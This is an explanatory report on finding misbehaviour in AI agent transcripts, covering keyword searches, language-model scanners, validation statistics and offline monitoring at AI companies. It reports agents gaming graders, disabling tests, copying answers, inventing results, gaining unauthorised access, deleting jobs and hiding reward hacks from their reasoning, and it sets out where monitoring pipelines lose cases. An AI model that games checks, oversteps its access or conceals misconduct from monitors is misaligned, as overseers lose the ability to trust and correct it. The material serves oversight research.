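Searching a whole archive for a fixed phrase costs almost nothing. UK AISI used this method to measure refusals. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of one model's transcripts and 10% of another's, and 31% of the second model's transcripts contained a warning about its maker's usage policy. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, mentions the 10% figure and the policy warnings but attributes each to a different agent. It omits the 30% figure and the model it came from, which refused most often.

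Keyword searches work less well when agents express the same thing in different ways. Dubois and colleagues describe a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" that found a few refusals. When the researchers read further, they found clear refusals that used none of these words, and the wording varied between generations of models. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same trouble when accidents were described in other words.

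Keyword search is best for stock phrases and for text that software always produces in the same form, such as "command not found". It can also find commands. For example, a search for the command that displays a project's history would list every agent that might have copied an old solution from it, but also many that had good reasons to look at it. Keyword search can miss an agent that writes a fixed answer into a program, because the agent may use no unusual words or commands.

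### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI looked for cheating by agents in transcripts it had already collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the search, divide cheating into "solution contamination", where the agent gets hold of information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to test.

| Test | What agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
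|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code, in which someone had fixed the bug | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or added code that served only the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit | At least 4.8% |

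People confirmed every case behind these figures. They are minimums because the scanner may have missed others.

CAISI's scanner gave each transcript to three language models. Each model also received the run's original score, the official solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what did and did not count. The models each returned the categories of cheating that applied, a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases whose average rating was at least 5.

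Averaging the three models' ratings reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also miss a problem that only one model detects. Ratings of 9, 3 and 1 average 4.3, which is too low for the transcript to be selected for review. A team looking for rare and serious incidents might do better to read every transcript that any of the three models rates highly, and accept more false alarms.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the scanner was developed. CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" questions, such as whether the agent had searched the internet at all or had solved the task differently from the official solution. People read the flagged runs and used them to write narrower rules. Where the three models disagreed, the rule was often unclear. CAISI stored the human judgements so that it could test later versions against them.

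Some of the errors came from missing information. The models had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the score. They also mistook legitimate solutions to security puzzles for shortcuts until they had the official solutions for comparison. The scanner raised fewer false alarms after CAISI clarified the rules in its prompts to the agents. One prompt had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code. CAISI doesn't give figures for these improvements, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

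### What a scanner costs and what it can see

People have to write and test a scanner's question and check its flags, and running the models costs money. In 2025, UK AISI paid about £30 to run one question on 90 transcripts of long, failed attempts, or about 33 pence per transcript. At that price, running one question on the hypothetical archive of 10,000 transcripts would cost about £3,300 if they were equally long. That is small compared with the cost of the time people would need to read them, but each additional question adds to the bill.

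UK AISI first gave its scanner whole transcripts, but found it more reliable with one message at a time. The scanner checked whether each message contained a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved. For three models, 20% to 60% of messages contained this statement, a request for more information or instructions to the user. For the two newest models, almost none did. A keyword search could not have measured this well, because the models gave up in so many different ways.

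But a scanner that reads one message at a time cannot detect contradictions between messages. UK AISI's scanner also read only the model's commentary, not its reasoning or tool calls. In the leap-year run, the only important text it would have read is "Leap years now work correctly". UK AISI acknowledged that the approach was basic and that it had only spot-checked the results.

Scanners work best for problems that a team can describe in advance and that may occur anywhere in a large archive. They miss problems the question doesn't cover and evidence that isn't in the text they receive. Dubois and colleagues found that some scanners began to carry out the task in the transcript instead of judging the transcript. This stopped when the prompt made clear where the transcript started and ended.

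### Docent and the leaked test questions

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team completed 21,730 runs on nine tests for about $40,000. It used Docent, a tool made by Transluce, to search transcripts from four of the tests.

The team uploaded the transcripts with their scores and wrote a simple question for each type of problem, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction. Docent passed the question and the transcripts to a language model, which picked out the runs that matched. Reading the matches shows reviewers what is wrong with the question. The team then refined each question, usually by turning it into a series of yes-or-no decisions, and ran it again. Finally, it compared how often passing and failing runs were flagged.

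The search turned up agents that had charged the wrong credit card and eight cases in which web agents had found official answers online. One test required agents to reproduce the results of published research by running its code. When they could not get the code to run, some agents searched it for clues, guessed the results from general knowledge, or typed made-up numbers into the program.

The most damaging problem was in the test software. The official agent for τ-Bench Airline received example conversations to learn from, and the file that held them contained questions from the test itself. The team discarded all the results from these runs, which had cost about $1,000, leaving 1,634 of the 2,184 transcripts it had searched. Final scores would not have revealed the leak, and a reviewer could have missed it by skipping the opening instructions, which are easy to ignore because they look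 the same in every run.

### Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is an open-source program that Meridian Labs built with UK AISI. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes it as a way to run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. A team first collects its transcripts in a database and removes incomplete runs. Reviewers can then search the messages and read some of them before deciding what to measure.

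Next the team writes a scanner, which can be a list of keywords or a question for a language model, and chooses which messages the scanner will read. In Dubois and colleagues' example, the researchers tried their scanner on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more, correcting its instructions as they went. For each transcript, the model gives an answer, an explanation and citations to particular messages, so a reviewer can go straight to those messages to check the answer.

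Scout can also store human labels and compare them with the scanner's. This makes it easier to notice when a change to the question has made the scanner worse.

Neither UK AISI nor the leaderboard team reports how many hours of reading these tools saved. The number is probably large, since nobody could have read every transcript for every question. A fair estimate would subtract the time reviewers still spend writing the questions, reading the flagged passages and labelling transcripts to test the scanner.

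### Comparing models

When several models attempt the same tasks with the same tools, differences in their behaviour probably come from the models. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on τ-Bench Airline, but that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy did not allow.

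On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models bypassed the intended vulnerability on the same few tasks. When models share an unusual behaviour like this, it suggests loopholes in the tasks more than a problem with any one model.

Hodoscope, an open-source tool released in 2026, helps reviewers make such comparisons without writing a question first. A language model summarises each action in every transcript, leaving out details such as file names. The program turns the summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together. It then colours the areas where one model's actions are more or less concentrated than those of the others. A reviewer clicks on a point in a coloured area, reads the action and follows the transcript backwards or forwards. The tool's developers wanted only the reviewer to decide whether the agent cheated, because they had seen scanners accept an agent's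 sophisticated excuses for reward hacking.

Reviewers tried the clustering method on Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite most of the code in a real software project after it has been removed. One cluster of actions, distinctive of the model MiniMax M2.5, contained commands for reading the project's history, where the original code was still available. The agent had copied the code from there, as had Claude Opus. MiniMax's score dropped significantly once this was no longer possible.

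Users of SWE-bench Verified had already reported a similar loophole, and CAISI had searched for it there, so a scanner given the right question might well have found this one. The map's advantage was that reviewers could find the loophole without first thinking of that question.

The method requires transcripts from several models, a summary of every action and a person with time to explore. It is suited to finding habits that one model has and others lack. If every model behaves the same way, no area stands out, so the method would probably have missed the leaked airline questions. It would probably also miss a single dangerous action among many thousands of ordinary ones. Leaving out file names might also hide the difference between an agent that reads a source file and one that reads the answers. The developers released Hodoscope before finishing their paper on it, without giving a figure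 for how much reading it saves.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

To test a scanner, a team compares its answers with people's. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner first and then choosing transcripts from each of its categories, flagged or not. The sample should also cover passes, failures and cases the scanner was unsure about. People label these transcripts, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what result the researchers expect. The team can then calculate precision and recall, or combine them in a single figure called F1:

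F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A scanner with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.64.

In the guide's example, a refusal scanner scored an almost perfect 0.998 on 400 labelled transcripts. However, refusals are among the easiest things to recognise, and a scanner for subtle cheating could do much worse. One researcher also provided all the labels. Some details are hard to reconcile. The guide describes the 400 transcripts as a quarter of the dataset but counts 1,247 in total, and it names GPT-5 as the model under test but then gives the score for Sonnet 4.

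The researchers then read the results, changed the definition of one kind of refusal to improve the scanner, and tested it again on the same transcripts. The second score may be too favourable, because they had used those transcripts to decide what to change. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend a final test on transcripts that were not used to write the question.

They also recommend a balanced sample, with similar numbers of transcripts from each category. This gives the team enough positive cases to learn from, but it also makes precision look far better than it will be in practice. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

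| | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 100 bad and 100 harmless | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Whole archive, with 20 bad and 9,980 harmless | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

The scanner is equally good in both rows. A team that expected 19 out of 20 flags to be right would find that only about one in 29 was. Before running a scanner on the whole archive, the team should recalculate precision for the prevalence it expects there.

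The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team checked only flagged runs, because looking for missed cases in such long transcripts was much harder. People agreed with 87% of 49 flags for one question, all 31 for another and 94% of 36 for a third. With only 31 flags, the false-alarm rate for the second question could still be as high as about 10%. The results show good precision but don't measure recall.

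### How far labellers agree

Dubois and colleagues think one careful person can label objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For matters of judgement, such as whether an output is harmful, they want several people, because labellers often disagree and have biases. The team can take a majority vote, and should read the cases where labellers disagreed to see whether the definition is at fault.

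A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the earlier example, the two reviewers agreed on 99.8% of the archive, but chance alone would produce about 99.6% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.5.

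The leaderboard team reports a kappa of 0.82 for one question, normally a sign of strong agreement, but the two labellers were language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two models can agree because both are right or because both wrongly accept the same excuse. Neither UK AISI, in its 2025 study, nor CAISI reports how often two people agreed about the same transcript. The best available guide is still the research on legal documents, where overlap between reviewers varied widely and was often below half. A question such as "Did the agent cheat?" may be just as hard to agree on, at least until the team has written down what counts as cheating.

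Disagreement between reviewers limits what a validation score can show. If reviewers disagree about a tenth of the transcripts, a scanner that matches one reviewer's labels perfectly may only be reproducing that reviewer's judgements.

### Comparisons between strategies

None of these groups tested which search strategy finds the most problems when reviewers have the same archive and the same number of hours. Dubois and colleagues write that much of what evaluators know comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for rigorous studies to compare strategies. They also list more basic open questions, such as how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer and how many labelled transcripts a team needs to test a scanner.

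UK AISI's study comes closest to comparing the methods, since it used reading, counts, keyword searches and scanners on the same nine models. Reading, counts and keyword searches each independently identified the model that kept refusing, and the scanners confirmed it. But ranking the methods by what each one found would be unfair, because that problem was obvious and the methods covered different parts of the archive. Reading covered failures on ten tasks, the scanners covered ten solved and ten unsolved tasks, and the counts covered everything.

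UK AISI's reviewers read transcripts first, then used counts to test an idea that came from the reading. They noticed that some models wrote long farewell messages, which they probably would not have thought to search for. They guessed that these models had also stopped using their tools, so they plotted message length against tool calls for ten tasks that no model had solved. The plots supported the guess.

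CAISI worked in the opposite order, starting with a broad scanner, then reading transcripts closely, then using a narrower scanner. Both orders found problems, but it is unclear whether one would find more than the other in the same number of hours.

### How developers check their own agents

Unlike evaluators, most people who use agents don't have time set aside for reading transcripts. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so the findings are self-reports from keen, experienced users.

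The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They rarely watched an agent as it ran, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. One described "eyeballing" the record to see whether the agent had done what it said. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest the developers worked this way because they had split their projects into small tasks, which agents finished quickly.

Some developers used rough cues, such as an unusually long run or conversation, to decide when something had gone wrong. One had noticed agents doing "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. UK AISI's reviewers also found length useful, but they could compare hundreds of attempts by the same model, while a developer usually has one run and a sense of how long it should take.

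Developers checked more carefully when more was at stake. One who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask how the code worked. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Reviewing was also tiring. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and after asking for one correction they felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

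The developers mostly read the agent's code rather than the transcript of how it was produced. This is sensible if the aim is working software, but it would miss anything that left no trace in the code, such as the agent sending a password to an outside server. Some developers also saved time by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the leap-year program passed all 42 of its tests.

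## Human review of flagged activity by deployed agents

Developers who read only an agent's finished code can miss other things the agent did while writing it. AI companies face this problem on a large scale because their staff use agents for much of their work, including safety research and training new models. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run scanners over the transcripts of their internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this "offline monitoring" because the scanner reads a transcript only after the agent has acted. People then read some of what the scanner flags and decide what to do.

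Unlike an evaluation team working through an archive, reviewers of deployed agents get new transcripts every day and can't hope to finish. They mostly read what programs have flagged.

### From transcript to escalation

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the company's pipeline in April, when staff were using a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Two scanners, both built on an earlier Claude model, covered most internal users. One read everything agents wrote in the most common scaffolds, including their reasoning. The other also read the prompt, which repeats the conversation so far, but covered only a 25% sample of the exchanges in those scaffolds in which an agent used a tool to act. A run with ten such exchanges has a 94% chance of having at least one sampled, and a late exchange also includes the earlier actions in its prompt.

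Each scanner flagged about 1% of what it read. Filters then removed common kinds of false alarm. For the scanner that read prompts, they discarded 95% of the flags, leaving about one exchange in 2,000. A program summarised what was left and sent about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Programs did nearly all the selection. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read about 50 runs a week, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each.

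When a reviewer found something strange, they reported it on Anthropic's internal chat, and staff decided how much effort to put into investigating. Staff might undo the damage, look for similar actions or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less likely to investigate rare failures that had no clear way of leading to a major incident, and that it had not evaluated how well its investigations worked.

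The pipeline alerted people to several of the model's most dangerous actions and to several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. However, it missed two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A scanner flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, and Anthropic wrote that it would have liked the pipeline to bring up both. Anthropic thinks this happened because the later stages focused on a short list of severe risks. Anyone who prioritizes a search by severity should expect to miss some incidents like these.

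### Transcripts that no scanner reads

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was "eligible" for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimate covers only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, and leaves about 6% to 25% of their traffic ineligible. "Eligible" means only that a scanner could have read the traffic. METR also found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI has since said that it fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

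An incident can go unnoticed for months if a search leaves out the transcripts that contain it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August came across a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident from January.

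Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. People could not have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts by hand, which would take about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. Finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search, because staff designed it already knowing what those incidents looked like. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be compatible with recall as low as 47%.

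Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### How losses multiply

A company finds a bad transcript only if a scanner reads it, the scanner flags it, the filters keep it and a person recognises the problem:

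Overall recall = coverage × share flagged × share kept × share recognised

Each share is a fraction of the bad transcripts that got through the previous stage. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, 100 of which contain serious misbehavior. The company scans 80% of them. The scanner flags 90% of the bad transcripts it reads and 1% of the harmless ones. Filters then discard 95% of all flags but keep 75% of the flags on bad transcripts. Finally, reviewers recognise two thirds of the bad transcripts they read and wrongly escalate a tenth of the harmless ones.

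| Stage | Bad transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Scanned | 80 | 799,920 |
| Flagged | 72 | 7,999 |
| Kept by filters | 54 | 350 |
| Escalated by a reviewer | 36 | 35 |

Overall recall is 36%, although no single stage loses more than a third of the cases that reach it. A perfect scanner would raise recall only to 40%. If reviewers recognised 90% of bad transcripts instead of two thirds, recall would rise to about 49%.

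A company can't always calculate the recall of its whole review pipeline correctly by measuring each stage separately and multiplying the results. Suppose half of all bad transcripts are obvious and half are subtle, and that the scanner and the reviewers each catch every obvious case and 20% of the subtle ones. Tested separately, each would catch 60%, which suggests a combined recall of 36%. The true figure is 52%, because both stages catch all the obvious cases. Multiplying can also overestimate recall, if the filters tend to discard the cases that the scanner is best at finding. Sending seeded cases through the whole pipeline avoids the problem if they resemble real ones.

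Anthropic argues that its pipeline does not have to catch every case. If a model misbehaves repeatedly, a single detection may be enough to start an investigation. If misses were independent, a pipeline with a recall of 36% would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of five cases.

To support this argument, Anthropic considers a model with the same small, independent chance of misbehaving at each of many opportunities. Whatever that chance is, the model has at most about a 37% probability of misbehaving exactly once, so it is more likely than not to misbehave either never or at least twice. But at the rate that produces the 37%, the probability of never misbehaving is also 37%, and the probability of misbehaving at least twice is 26%. Among models that misbehave at all at that rate, only 42% would do so more than once, and the share is lower for rarer misbehavior. The argument therefore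 works for habitual misbehavior but doesn't help much with a rare, serious incident.

### What companies report about accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic test their scanners with seeded cases that contain harmful actions. GovAI objects that the results the companies publish do not let outsiders judge the pipeline as a whole. Anthropic reports how often its scanners flag the seeded cases, but not how many of them reach a human reviewer. In the invented example, a company could truthfully report that its scanner flags 90% of bad transcripts while its staff find 36% of them.

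The April document partly answers this. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filtering stage brought four to a researcher's attention. With five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also wrote that it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the figure may have been out of date when people read it. The test ended when a transcript reached a researcher, so it didn't measure whether the researcher would have recognised the problem.

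OpenAI reports that its scanner flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose there are 20 bad transcripts, and employees report only the 5 most blatant. A scanner that flags those 5 and 3 of the 15 subtler ones has flagged everything the employees reported, but its recall is only 40%. The comparison can still reveal that a scanner misses obvious cases.

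GovAI wants companies to publish the share of agents' output that they monitor in each type of use, the share of seeded cases that reach a person, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make seeded cases resemble real attacks. Invented misbehavior could easily be more blatant than real misbehavior, and so easier to detect. Anthropic's prompt-reading scanner flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behavior, but only five of seven internal transcripts that staff had chosen because the agent was reckless or created a security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to establish that the scanner does worse on real cases.

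Developers may have good reason to withhold some of this information. Anthropic leaves details of gaps in its coverage out of the public version of its document, partly to keep them out of later models' training data. The overall percentages GovAI asks for would reveal much less than a list of gaps, so publishing them seems mostly compatible with keeping those details private.

Few figures on delay are public. In one OpenAI incident, the company's system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run (Rein 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, which links to OpenAI's account). A single incident can't establish what is typical, but a company that reported only the time to the first flag would leave out most of the delay in this one, which came after human review had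 begun.

METR has also examined Anthropic's case that its safeguards are good enough. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not monitoring or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

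The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its evidence and reasoning without testing the pipeline themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but kept its conclusions. If the risk is considered low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reason will weaken as models improve, and the case for low risk will depend more on monitoring.

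### A queue of mostly false flags

In the invented example, only one flag in 112 is real before filtering. A reviewer who dismissed all 8,071 flags without reading them would be right 99% of the time and find no real problems, so the share of correct decisions is useless as a measure of performance. Because dismissing a flag is nearly always correct, a reviewer also gets little warning when dismissing flags has become a habit. Staff in security operations centres, who watch company networks for attacks, call a similar problem alert fatigue.

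Filters help a great deal even when they lose real cases. Reading all 8,071 flags at ten minutes each would take 1,345 hours, while reading the 404 that the filters keep would take 67. A reviewer who spent those 67 hours on a random sample of unfiltered flags would find about 4 real cases, compared with 54 in the filtered queue. Filtering also raises the share of real cases in the reviewer's reading from less than 1% to 13%, which should make it easier to stay alert to them.

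When Anthropic checked its training environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, it had trouble with both the number of flags and people's judgement of them. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and faults began to accumulate faster than staff could remove or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

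Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company doesn't say how often this happened or why. Heavy workloads or vague criteria seem at least as likely a cause as the prevalence effect, in which people become reluctant to report rare targets, because more than a tenth of the environments had faults. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its scanners more precise. Tighter criteria should help if reviewers were unsure what counted as a fault, but could make the backlog worse if they were short of time.

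These were training tasks rather than transcripts of agents at work, but the reviewer's decision is much the same. A second reading of dismissed flags would again be worthwhile. In the example, reviewers dismiss 333 transcripts, 18 of which contain problems. A second reader who recognised every problem would find one about every three hours, compared with one every 71 hours among the flags that the filters discard.

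### When the reasoning stops mentioning the problem

An agent's reasoning often contains the clearest evidence of misbehavior, and developers can accidentally destroy that evidence during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

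During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

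Teams watching this run would have reached different conclusions depending on what they counted. If reward hacks increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, they rose 26% from the start of the run to the end.

| What a team counts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Those the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Those the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

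Cheating had increased, but only a team that checked the solutions would have seen this. A team that searched the reasoning for keywords could have concluded that the problem had more than halved, and one that read the reasoning carefully would have found slightly fewer cases than before.

Google's result comes from one small run, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in other models. Anthropic found in 2026 that it had also accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and has added technical safeguards against doing so again. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's accident as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

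A change like this can lower a pipeline's recall even while everyone in it works as well as before. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of the reward hacks that the agent mentions in its reasoning and 50% of the rest. If the agent leaves 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, the scanner flags 90% overall, as in the invented pipeline. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the scanner flags 79%, and the number of bad transcripts that reviewers escalate falls from 36 to about 31. If the company kept testing the scanner with old seeded cases in which the agent discusses what it is doing, it would not notice the drop. It would need new cases in which the only evidence is the agent's actions, such as the added line of code in the leap-year run.

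## What intelligence failures show about missed signals

Intelligence agencies, like review teams, collect more than their staff can read. After a surprise attack, investigators often find that somebody already had a report that could have raised the alarm. Similarly, Anthropic found that a scanner had flagged two destructive incidents that no reviewer saw. Historians, psychologists and official inquiries have blamed intelligence failures on irrelevant material, fixed expectations, divided responsibility and the effects of false alarms. Review teams need to know which explanation fits their own misses, because each needs a different remedy.

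### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

Japanese aircraft surprised the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, although American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter (1962) argued in *Pearl Harbor* that the United States had the relevant evidence but failed to pick it out. She called clues to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise". She judged that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

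Some of the noise that drew attention away from Hawaii consisted of accurate warnings about other places. According to *Uncertain Oracle*, a US Army history, Army and Navy intelligence predicted that Japan would attack British or Dutch territory, Guam or the Philippines on 30 November or 7 December. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Other warnings concerned Siberia and, most often, the Panama Canal, as History News Network recounts.

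In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by October. It now looks like an unmistakable signal, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, so the officers who read the message could take it for ordinary spying.

Suppose an analyst thought there was a 2% chance of an attack on Hawaii. Suppose also that Tokyo would certainly send such a request before an attack, and had a 50% chance of sending it even if it planned no attack. The request should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 4%. After the attack, people stop asking how often Tokyo would have sent the same request without attacking, so the request seems to have been much stronger evidence than it was. Reviewers face the same ambiguity when an agent opens the test files before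 changing a program, because a careful agent may do this as well as one that plans to cheat.

Northridge, in a CIA article also called *Pearl Harbor*, put more weight on national stereotypes and wishful thinking than on noise. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California. The signal was strong, but the officer already had a harmless explanation for it, which supports Northridge's view. A review team needs better filters if noise causes most misses, but better filters may not help if expectations are the cause, because the people who design the filters share those expectations.

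### Fitting evidence to an existing view

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that the former CIA officer Richards Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986 about how expectations shape analysts' use of evidence. Heuer thought analysts usually form a picture first and then choose puzzle pieces to fit it, rather than gathering pieces until a picture appears, as many people imagine. They easily absorb evidence that agrees with their view, and overlook or explain away the rest.

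The order in which people see evidence can also matter. The book's chapter *Perception* describes a series of drawings that gradually change from a man into a woman. People who start with the man keep seeing a man for longer. Someone who starts a transcript by reading a hundred messages of competent work could be similarly slow to notice that the agent has started to cheat.

The same habit led to a false alarm in 2002, when US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in machines for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so analysts could treat even a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the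 programme. A reviewer who has caught a model cheating several times could similarly mistake its next odd but honest run for cheating.

Heuer doubted that more information would correct a mistaken view. The chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. Each looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse's past performance and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 most useful. They then ranked the top five horses in 40 real races, with the names removed, four times per race, using more of their chosen facts each time.

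On average, the handicappers were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5. Three got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same. But all eight became more confident. With 5 facts their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and with more they were overconfident. According to Slovic's own account, reprinted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), their rankings also changed more between two judgments of the same race when they had more facts.

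An experiment with 32 psychologists had a similar result. They read a man's case file in four parts and answered the same 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their confidence rose sharply, but their accuracy hardly improved. However, *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* reports that people who had more information made better estimates and were less overconfident.

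The design of the handicapper study may explain part of the difference. The handicappers picked their most useful facts first, so each later batch held facts they had rated less useful. A reviewer usually can't rank the messages in a transcript before reading them, and the decisive one may be in the part still unread. The experiment therefore only weakly supports stopping early. It is better evidence that a reviewer's growing confidence while reading doesn't show that their judgement is improving.

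Heuer thought most new information only adds detail to what analysts already know, and that they gain more from correcting a fact that matters to the conclusion or learning which facts matter. In the leap-year run, a reviewer would learn more from one test on a different leap year, which would settle the question, than from fifty more messages of successful tests.

People are also poor at describing how they make judgements. Heuer cites studies, including one of stock market analysts, in which a statistical model of people's actual decisions described those decisions better than the people themselves did. A reviewer who writes a scanner's question by explaining how they recognise cheating may therefore leave out the cue they rely on most. The team can check for this by running the question on transcripts the reviewer has already judged.

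Expectations are also useful. The CIA article *Combating Mindset* argues that experienced analysts can usually rely on their expectations, which are based on a lot of hard work. But when misbehavior is rare, a reviewer who always expects a harmless transcript will nearly always be right and still miss every case of misbehavior.

### Reports that nobody put together

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several agencies held reports about the people involved. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two of the future hijackers to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. The agency learned that one had a US visa, and by March it knew that the other had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for either man to be added to the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for both on the day of the attacks.

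In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that al-Qaeda might be sending people to American flight schools. In August, officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had worried his instructors. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to draw on information from across the government and assign follow-up work. According to Zarate and Sokolski, the Commission prominently cited Wohlstetter's book, which had described how evidence was similarly scattered among the military services in 1941.

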